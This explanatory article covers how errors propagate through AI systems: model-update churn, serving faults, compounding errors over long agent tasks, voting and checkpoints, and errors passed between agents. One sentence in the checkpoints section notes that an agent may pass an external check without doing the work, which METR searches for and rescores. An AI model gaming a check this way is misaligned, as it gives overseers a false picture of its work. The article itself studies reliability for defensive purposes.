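Probabilities are useful only if they reflect how often the perception component is right. In the Lyft data, the top label had an average probability above 90%, and the probabilities were overconfident even when labels changed. Too much uncertainty also causes problems. The planner that Shah and colleagues used keeps the car out of an area that contains the other vehicle's predicted position with a chosen probability, plus extra room for the size of both vehicles. For a probability of 95% and equal uncertainty in every direction, the radius before adding that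 room is

r = σ × √(−2 × ln 0.05) ≈ 2.45 × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the prediction. If σ is 0.5 metres, the radius is about 1.2 metres. If the predictor doubles σ without good reason, the radius grows to about 2.4 metres, which could make the car swerve or brake for a vehicle that will stay in its own lane.

### An independent way to brake

The measures described so far are meant to improve the information that reaches the planner. An independent braking system, with its own sensors and rules, can stop the car even if the planner receives the wrong information. Volvo simulated how its factory system would have responded in Tempe, with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and direction. Emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed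 to below 10 mph in the other three.

The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided stronger evidence by driving the same model of Volvo towards a moving dummy with a bicycle on a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Volvo's simulated braking began only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so being able to brake hard immediately probably mattered more than recognising the emergency earlier.

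An independent braking system doesn't delay the main one, but it can brake for false alarms, and the two can interfere with each other. Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority, then left Volvo's emergency braking on during automated driving. Uber also removed the one-second delay and allowed its own software to brake to reduce the force of a collision. It raised the limit on how quickly braking can increase from 5 to 20 m/s² per second, so reaching 7 m/s² takes 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4.

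Uber reported no increase in false alarms after these changes, but at the time it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The result is therefore weak evidence about driving at 45 mph, where sudden braking is more dangerous.

Uber also put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. A human operator can notice hazards that every sensor misses, but the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so this safeguard may weaken as the software improves.

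## A model update that disturbs the components around it

The path predictor in Uber's car relied on labels from another component. Developers regularly replace such components with newer versions, which changes the input to everything that uses their output. An update that makes one model more accurate can therefore make the whole system worse.

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) summarised the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They were writing about machine-learning systems in general, and included changes to input data, training settings and thresholds as well as models.

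### How components come to depend on each other's errors

Entanglement means that developers can't improve one part of a system in isolation, because the effect of changing it depends on all the other parts. For example, three classifiers might sort ten photographs into cats and dogs by majority vote. A gets photographs 1 and 2 wrong, B gets 3 and 4 wrong, and C gets 5 and 6 wrong. At least two of the three are right about every photograph, so the vote is always correct. A new version of A gets only photograph 3 wrong. A's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but A and B are now both wrong about photograph 3, so the vote's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

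A correction cascade begins when developers train one model to correct another's output for a slightly different task. Suppose a model predicts delivery times well in cities but 10 minutes too low in rural areas, and a second model learns to add 10 minutes there. If developers later improve the first model so that its rural predictions are only 2 minutes too low, the second model still adds 10, and the final prediction is 8 minutes too high. Sculley and colleagues recommend giving the first model the information it needs to distinguish the two cases, or training a separate model for the second task.

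An undeclared consumer is a program that uses a model's output without the model's developers knowing, perhaps by reading it from a log file. For example, a fraud model might give a score of 0.8 to a group of payments, of which only 60% are fraudulent. Another team's program blocks every payment scoring 0.8 or more. When the developers correct the scores, these payments get 0.6 and the program lets them all through. The new scores are more accurate, but nobody knew that the program's threshold had to change with them. If the developers had restricted access to the model's output, the other team would have had to make itself known.

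Even known consumers can have this problem. The fraud-detection company Sift reports in *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* that most of its customers' uses are sensitive to shifts in the distribution of its scores, including those caused by improvements to the model.

### Why a better average can hide new errors

Prediction churn is the share of inputs on which a new version of a model gives a different output from the old one. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, defined it for classifiers with two classes, where every changed answer either fixes an error or introduces one:

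gain in accuracy = share fixed − share broken

churn = share fixed + share broken

If accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, the new version may have fixed 1% of the cases and broken none, for a churn of 1%. Or it may have fixed 10% and broken 9%, for a churn of 19%. The accuracy gain is the same, but other components have to handle 19 times as many changed answers in the second case.

High churn also makes an improvement harder to confirm. Engineers can run both versions on many unlabelled examples and pay people to label only those on which the versions disagree. Suppose the new version is one percentage point more accurate. With a churn of 1%, it is right in every disagreement, and ten labels are enough for statistical significance. With a churn of 19%, it is right in only 10 out of 19. Cormier and colleagues estimate that confirming the improvement then takes almost 1,000 labels. That is optimistic,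 because significance requires the new version to be right in 527 of 1,000 disagreements and the expected number is 526, so the test would succeed only about half the time.

Their remedy changes the targets that the new version learns from. Let y be the correct class, written as +1 or −1, and f(x) the old version's score, whose sign gives its chosen class. The new target is

α × f(x) + (1 − α) × y, if the old version was right

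ε × y, if the old version was wrong

With α and ε both set to 0.5, an example of class +1 that the old version scored at 0.4 gets a target of 0.7. If the old score was −0.4, the target is 0.5. Both targets favour the correct class, but the target of 0.7 also draws the new version towards the old one, and the target of 0.5 puts less pressure on it to change.

Cormier and colleagues tested this with three training algorithms on each of three datasets. Churn fell by 14 to 46%, and the new version's accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. The chance of confirming the improvement with 100 labels rose from 42% to 87% in one case, but it fell in three of the nine cases because the method had also removed some useful changes. In a further test, setting α above 0.8 sharply reduced accuracy.

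Later methods specifically target negative flips, which are changes from a right answer to a wrong one. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measure these flips as a share of the answers that the old version got right. In the example, that share is either 0% or 10% (9 out of 90). *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) makes having no negative flips a constraint during training, and finds that combining several models also reduces them. According to *FlipGuard* (2024), focal distillation, an earlier method for image classifiers, gives certain training examples more weight to reduce negative flips.

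*MUSCLE* (2024) extends the idea to language models. It argues that a new version that can't give a better answer should at least stay consistent with what users expect, so a change from one wrong answer to another also matters. It also points out that negative flips are a poor measure for tasks such as summarising, where answers vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. All these methods require control over training, so a company that rents a commercial model can't use them.

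### Questions that newer GPT versions answered worse

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured such changes in three successive versions of OpenAI's GPT. They asked each version 900 questions, 50 times each, and counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test. They also ran the same procedure on 1,000 random shuffles of the version labels and found no reliable changes in at least 95% of them.

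| Update | Test | Change in average accuracy (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
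| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update made the model reliably worse on some questions, even when it raised the average score. The shares of questions affected are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Xu and Wu avoided tests on which the models were nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

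The loss in the last row shrinks from 3.9 points to 0.04 under a looser scoring rule that ignores surface formatting. A person reading the answers might hardly notice the difference, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found similar problems in a small manual test of Claude models, some of which added explanations when the prompt asked only for code.

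Predicting which answers an update will break is difficult. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs on open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The new version's confidence in its answer worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities the two versions gave to the same text helped more often. Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky questions back to the old version, which requires keeping it running.

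### Three serving faults under unchanged model names

A model's behaviour can also change even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and hardware that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. Outsiders can't check most of the company's account.

The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually returned to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

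The second fault came from a wrong setting on 25 August. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that didn't fit the text, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault was in how the server narrows the vocabulary to the most probable candidates before choosing a token. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable token sometimes went missing at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they traced the problem to operations that ran at different levels of precision, fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. As in a correction cascade, this repair exposed an error in another component, the fast, approximate search for the candidates, which the workaround had been hiding. The search sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

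The faults affected programs as well as readers. According to a status notice that Willison quotes, Claude Opus 4.1 had quality problems for 56.5 hours, including malformed responses and trouble calling tools in Claude Code.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests and released changes to small groups first, but none of this revealed the faults. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer may still pass. Another is that the tests were too noisy. If a model passes 80% of 1,000 test questions, chance can typically shift the result by up to about 13 questions from run to run. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect only about eight questions, which is within that variation.

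Anthropic fixed the third fault by switching to an exact search, which is slightly less efficient. It now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, to catch errors such as the misrouting. This suggests its earlier tests didn't always follow the same route as customers' requests. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, and the symptoms differed between platforms.

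### Testing a new version before release

Engineers run a regression set, a fixed collection of inputs with known correct outputs, on every new version. They can use it to check the format of an answer as well as its content. *AI Assurance* (2026) notes that a single user query may pass through separate model calls for a safety check, classification, rewriting, answering and formatting, and that each needs retesting when the model changes. Because these calls are entangled, the whole sequence needs testing too.

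A regression set tests only the inputs it contains. Cormier and colleagues give the example of a change that affects 0.1% of inputs, or only about ten in a set of 10,000. Running each question once can also mislead. In Xu and Wu's data, single runs showed a change from right to wrong on only 87 of 202 reliable losses, and on another 88 questions that weren't reliable losses.

A metamorphic test changes an input in a known way and checks whether the two outputs are related as expected, so it doesn't need the correct answer for either input. For example, changing the separator in a prompt shouldn't change the answer. If a language model adds up an expense claim of €40 for a train, €25 for lunch and €60 for a hotel, reordering the items shouldn't change the total, and adding €20 for parking should raise it by €20. The table shows how two faulty versions of the model would do on these tests.

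| Items in the claim | Expected relation | Version that skips the last item | Version that skips hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, lunch, hotel | – | €65 | €65 |
| Hotel, train, lunch | Same total | €100, fails | €65, passes |
| Train, lunch, hotel, parking | €20 more | €125, fails | €85, passes |

The test catches the first version without anyone working out that the correct total is €125. It misses the second, whose totals are all €60 too low but consistent with each other. A regression set that contained this claim would catch both, but engineers can run the metamorphic test on thousands of real claims that nobody has labelled. Because a language model's answers can vary between runs, they should compare how often the old and new versions fail instead of relying on a single failure.

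### Comparing versions on real requests

Engineers can also send each real request to both versions and show users only the old version's answer. This measures churn in actual use, but it requires running both models. Two differently worded answers may mean the same thing, and when the answers do differ, someone still has to judge which is better. This method also can't show how people would respond to the new answers, because nobody receives them.

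A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users, then to more if nothing goes wrong. Because real users and programs depend on the new version's answers, the release can reveal an undeclared consumer when that consumer breaks. Rare faults are easy to miss. If 1% of 100,000 daily requests go to the new version, a fault that affects one request in 1,000 will appear about once a day. Faults that depend on later conditions can also be missed, as when Anthropic's misrouting worsened more than three weeks after it began.

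Returning to the old version can also disturb other components. In the example with 19% churn, the update broke 9% of the cases, but reversing it would break the 10% it had fixed. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that judge search results and found that reversing a successful upgrade can cause substantially more new errors than the upgrade did.

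### Pinned versions and output monitoring

Pinning means requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of the latest. It lets developers decide when to change versions, but it keeps only the model fixed. Pinning Claude Opus 4.1 would not have prevented the 56.5 hours of problems, because the model's name and version stayed the same.

The program around the model can also change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API that other developers use. Willison (2026) quotes its description of one of these changes in a post of the same title. The program was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept doing so on every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

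Developers who run their own models also have to keep the software environment fixed. In *The Impact of Environment Configurations on the Stability of AI-Enabled Systems*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues (2025) ran 30 open-source projects while changing one setting at a time. Model performance changed in 23% of them between Linux and macOS, in 20% between two types of processor, and in about 17% between versions 3.7 and 3.8 of the programming language Python, but in none between versions 3.6 and 3.7. Most of the projects they considered failed to run in at least one environment, so the study covers only the more portable ones.

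A pinned commercial model also stops working when its provider retires it. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined thousands of changes to open-source programs and estimated that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, though not all of the programs that moved late had visibly failed. The share of late moves was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, but only about 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. One program that identified dog breeds hid the error caused by the missing model and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

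Output monitoring could have caught that failure. It tracks figures such as how often the model gives each answer, how long its replies are and how many of them other programs can't read, and it raises an alarm when these figures change. After the second serving fault, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. But monitoring totals can miss churn. If a model sends 20% of customer messages to the billing department both before and after an update, the total looks stable even if half of the messages it now sends there would have gone elsewhere before.

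## Long tasks in which early errors affect later steps

In a long task, an agent's actions and their results become part of the model's input for later steps, so an error at step 5 can still affect step 500.

### The chance of finishing without an error

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before it, and the agent never repairs an error. The task succeeds only if every step does, so

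P(success) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

With p = 0.99, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. Setting pⁿ equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for n gives the length at which the agent still reaches that rate:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this is 69 steps.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Length with 50% success | Length with 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 34 steps | 11 steps |
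| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that short tests can understate progress. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on a benchmark of single questions, but it halves the error rate, which doubles the length of the tasks an agent can finish.

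The model assumes that errors are independent and that agents never repair them, and both assumptions may be false. It overestimates success on long tasks if one error makes the next more likely, and underestimates it if agents repair some of their errors.

### Errors that make later errors more likely

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words an integer between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

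They tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake, while a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about a 50% chance of reaching turn 69.

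The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. This measure counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the true total is 40 but the model has reported 42, and the next word is worth 5, then 47 counts as correct. So the decline isn't just the result of the first mistake being carried forward.

Accuracy may fall during a long task because the text grows longer. It may also fall because of errors already in the text, since a language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so length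 matters. It fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

Larger models stayed accurate over more turns but were no better at handling earlier errors. Three with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still dropped when the history contained mistakes. The Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before each answer, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training with rewards may have made them less likely to imitate the earlier text. The experiment also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, which may have helped them treat each turn independently.

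Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more realistic work by reading annotated records of agents that had failed at their tasks. They judged that 48% of the failures at household tasks in a simulated home resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% of those in online shopping and 20% of those on general research questions. In one failure, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are rough because the researchers had to decide which failures fitted, and an agent can repeat an action for other reasons.

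Length also affects some abilities more than others, so a single error rate per step hides differences between them. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) separated three parts of a long task: recognising a record that has appeared before, processing the current record and keeping a count. Errors in recognising duplicates increased over the run, mainly because the earlier copy was further back and because the model mistook new records for old ones. Processing stayed about as accurate, and the count contained no errors until Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step, which made it fail in every run.

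### How well models repair their own errors

Suppose 1% of steps go wrong, but the agent corrects nine out of ten errors before they affect later steps. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as if it had made a tenth as many errors.

Models can correct their own earlier errors to some extent. Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total at each turn and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum. The Gemma3 models, which wrote out their reasoning, became more accurate in the early turns. But the checks used so much text that the models reached their length limit sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Claude has also recovered from isolated mistakes, and this helped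 to hide Anthropic's serving faults.

In another test, models received many words at once and had to report only the final sum. GPT-5 handled 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, and large models that answered without any reasoning failed when given more than six. If GPT-5 corrected no errors along the way, its error rate was at most about one in 9,800 steps. But the test scored only the final sum, so GPT-5 could have made more errors and corrected them in its reasoning. All these models date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

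### Testing a constant failure rate on real tasks

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how success declines with length on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

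Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human work. This is the simple model again, with minutes in place of steps. It predicts a fixed ratio between the two horizons, whatever the failure rate:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

The measured ratios are much lower than a constant failure rate would produce. In May 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Blockchain.News article *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives its 80% horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the ratio is at most about 0.19. With a constant failure rate, that 80% horizon would correspond to a 50% horizon of only 9.6 hours.

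This comparison is weak on its own because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set take people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Estimates below the 16-hour limit can also be very uncertain. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated horizon of 12 hours.

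GPT-5 provides a better test because its horizons are far below the limit. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post by tdo (2025), quotes METR's figures of 25 minutes for 80% success and 2 hours 17 minutes for 50%, a ratio of 0.18. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also suggests that success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length squares the chance of success, so the rate for the longer tasks should have been about 21%. In March, the figures were 23% and 13%, and a constant rate would have given about 5% for the longer tasks.

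Success therefore declines more slowly with length than the simple model predicts. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord withdrew his proposal after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

P(success at length t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the scale. The failure rate is constant when k is 1, falls over time when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents were around 0.6, which gives a ratio of 0.15 between the horizons. The estimate for humans was about 0.37.

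The choice of curve matters most for users who need high reliability. Given GPT-5's 50% horizon, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while a k of 0.6 implies about seven seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but Ord notes that it can put the 99% horizon 20 times higher. He concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

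### Why the curve can mislead

Ord read the curve as a sign that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, but differences between tasks could produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work on half of all tasks, and a 50% chance on the other half. Its average success rate is then 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks and 43% on three-hour tasks. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it seems to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third because the longer tasks that succeed are mostly the easier ones.

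In METR's data, success rates differ widely even among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

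Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of METR's type with a ratio below a quarter is compatible with a falling, constant or rising failure rate within tasks. The ratios of 0.18 and 0.19 are both below a quarter, so they rule out a single constant rate for all tasks, but not a constant rate within each task.

Repeated runs can help show whether the failure rate rises during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk as one run of a similar two-hour task. In the example, both one-hour runs succeed on 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 53% of tasks, the same as the success rate for two-hour tasks. If the failure rate rose during a task, the second hour would be riskier than the first, and a two-hour run would succeed less often than two one-hour runs both would.

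Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older of two data releases, results for all five of the strongest models pointed to a rate that rises on average. In the newer release, the same was true of three of the five models that Zhao could test the same way, using runs launched at different times. But when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people's attempts, none of the ten strongest models in the newer release showed a clear rise.

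A rising rate would fit Sinha and colleagues' finding that errors lead to more errors. It could also mean that difficulty for an AI agent increases faster than the time a person needs to complete a task. Zhao notes that the data can't distinguish these explanations, because no task appears at more than one length. The test also assumes that repeated runs fail independently and that long tasks vary no more in difficulty than short ones.

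### A learner that drifts away from its examples

The same problem appeared earlier in imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. A program that learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver trains on many examples of a car in the middle of its lane and few of a car near the edge. If a mistake moves the car towards the edge, the program is in a situation that its training barely covered, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

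Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 how much this can cost. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step while the program is still in familiar situations, and T the number of steps. In the worst case, the program never recovers, so a first mistake at step t spoils that step and all the later ones. The expected number of spoiled steps is then at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T × (T + 1) / 2

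With ε at 1 in 10,000, the program takes about 0.5 wrong steps on average in a task of 100 steps and about 2 in a task of 200, so doubling the length quadruples that number. If the program recovered straight after each mistake, the average would be ε × T, or 0.01 wrong steps in the shorter task and 0.02 in the longer one. The usual remedy is to let the program act during training and have the expert show what to do in the situations it reaches, so that it also learns to recover from mistakes.

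Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, instead of choices from a list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in control systems that seem harmless. With discrete choices such as tokens, the growth is at most polynomial, as in the formula above.

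The rule for components in sequence explains how errors can grow exponentially. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by 1.1 and adds a new error of 0.001. After 100 steps, the error is about 138. If each step multiplies the existing error by 0.9 instead, the total never exceeds 0.01. A program that copies an expert perfectly on the recorded path can still have a multiplier above 1 slightly off that path, because the recordings don't show how the expert would return to it.

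Demonstrations that vary enough to cover those nearby situations avoid the problem, and more complex ways of representing the program's choices can reduce it. But if the physical system is unstable, like a stick balanced on end, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can be guaranteed to keep errors from growing exponentially.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, kept errors from accumulating by splitting a task into its smallest steps and having language-model agents vote on each one. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A system that never corrects its errors would have to average at most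 one error per 1.5 million steps or so to have even a 50% chance of finishing without one.

Voting greatly reduces the error rate if the errors are independent. Suppose each answer is wrong 1% of the time and the system takes the majority of three. The majority can be wrong only if at least two answers are, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 0.03%. The length with 50% success rises from 69 steps to about 2,300, for three times as many answers. Over a million steps, this would still leave about 300 errors.

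Meyerson and colleagues asked for more answers whenever the vote was close. This added little to the cost because most steps needed only three votes. The system finished without an error even under their simpler rule, in which the first answer to receive three votes wins. With a 1% error rate per answer, that rule would leave about 10 errors on average over the whole puzzle, compared with about 0.01 at a rate of 0.1%, so each agent still has to be quite accurate.

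Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting hardly helped Gemma3 with the running total. One likely reason is that every vote came from a model reading the same history, including its earlier mistakes. In the puzzle, each agent handled a single move with a short prompt, so there was no long history of errors to copy.

Voting can't remove errors that all the voters share. Suppose that every agent gives the same wrong answer on 0.1% of steps, and another 0.9% of answers are wrong independently. Three votes cut the independent errors to about 0.02%, but the shared ones remain. The task length at which half of attempts succeed is then about 560 steps, instead of the 2,300 it would be if all the errors were independent. More votes could not raise it above 693. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that a few steps took many more rounds of voting than the rest, which suggested shared errors. They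 reduced these by discarding answers that showed signs of confusion, such as excessive length or the wrong format, before counting the votes. Varying the prompt, as in voting over paraphrases, may also make agents less likely to share errors.

Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Each move in the puzzle names a disk and a peg, and the rules and the strategy in the prompt determine which move is right. If ten agents each write a research plan, no two plans will match, and a plan that resembles most of the others isn't necessarily good. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included work of this kind. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so a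 vote among those evaluations could not have selected a useful one.

### Checkpoints, external checks and retries

A checkpoint is a saved state that an agent can return to after a failure. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and a reliable check can tell whether the work so far is correct. If the agent checks only at the end, it needs an average of 2.7 attempts, or about 273 steps. If it checks its work and saves a checkpoint every ten steps, it repeats only the ten steps that failed and needs an average of about 111 steps.

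The work saved by checkpoints grows rapidly with the length of the task. For 1,000 steps, the agent would need about 23,000 complete attempts without checkpoints, but about 1,106 steps with them. Verified speculation, one of the remedies for differing answers at temperature zero, applies the same idea to single tokens. Checking after every step would waste the least work on retries, but it would require ten times as many checks, so it is worthwhile only if each check takes little work.

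These figures depend on how reliably the check catches errors. If it misses one failed stretch in 20, about 0.5% of the accepted stretches contain an error. The 100-step task then succeeds about 95% of the time, still far better than 37%, but the 1,000-step task succeeds only about 59% of the time.

An external check uses something other than the model's own judgement, such as a calculator that recomputes a total or tests that run a new program. In the running-total experiment, the model checked its own work and could make the same kind of mistake twice, which an external check avoids. But an agent may find a way to pass the check without doing the work. METR therefore searches its runs for such cases, automatically and by hand, and rescores them where necessary.

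A retry helps only if it can turn out differently. At temperature zero, the same model with the same input will usually repeat its mistake, so the system has to sample at random, change the prompt or add the error message from the failed check. If the model can't do a step at all, none of these will help. GPT-5 failed one third of the medium-length tasks on every attempt, and more retries would not have solved them.

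Returning to a checkpoint also removes the failed attempt from the text the model reads, which should reduce self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues found that showing a Gemma3 model only its most recent turns kept it accurate for longer. That works for a running total because the last total contains everything the model needs. An agent that has to recognise a record from 300 steps earlier would lose the information it needs.

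A written summary can carry such information forward, but it also needs testing. In Serval's experiment, listing the already-seen records before each step reduced errors in recognising duplicates but did not eliminate them. When the rules were repeated before each step, these errors appeared within 25 steps in every run.

An agent can't undo some steps by returning to a checkpoint. It can restore a file from a saved copy, but it can't unsend an email or reliably recover a payment. Actions that can't be reliably undone have to be checked beforehand, and a person may have to check them if no program can.

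## Errors passed between language-model agents

Many systems divide a long task among several language-model agents, which work from each other's messages. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a team of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher takes figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into prose, and a reviewer checks the text. Only the researcher sees the filings, and each later agent receives only the text the previous one wrote.

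In one example, a researcher agent reports that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when the true figure was $63.1 billion. The analyst agent calculates from the false figure that costs rose by 8.3% in a year. That implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before, so they actually fell by 4%. The writer agent describes "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer agent can check only whether the report is consistent with itself. Nothing in the text contradicts the false claims, and the reviewer approves the analysis as sound.

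### Four states and three checks

Singh and Pawar model this as a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. A false claim starts as a raw fact, which anyone with the filing can look up. It then becomes a derived result, such as the 8.3%, then part of a narrative, and finally an approved conclusion, a state they call invisible.

To measure the transitions, they used 140 questions about real filings and altered 346 figures in the researcher's answers, changing amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. At each handoff, a simple program called a gate compared the numbers in the text with reference values and passed corrections to the next agent. The "escape probability" at a handoff is the share of the 346 errors that the gate didn't catch.

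| Handoff | Form of the error | Escape probability | Wrong figures still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | Raw fact | 24.6% | 96.8% |
| Analyst to writer | Derived result | 48.3% | 70.2% |
| Writer to reviewer | Narrative | 89.3% | 24.6% |

They recommend placing the first check straight after the researcher and the second after the analyst. They consider the third check a poor use of limited resources.

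The last column weakens the claim that nearly 90% of errors become unrecoverable once they are part of a narrative. The escape probabilities count all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text, and three quarters had disappeared by the time the third gate ran. The gates caught roughly 78%, 74% and 43% of the wrong figures still present. Prose seems to hide errors, but much less than the escape probabilities suggest.

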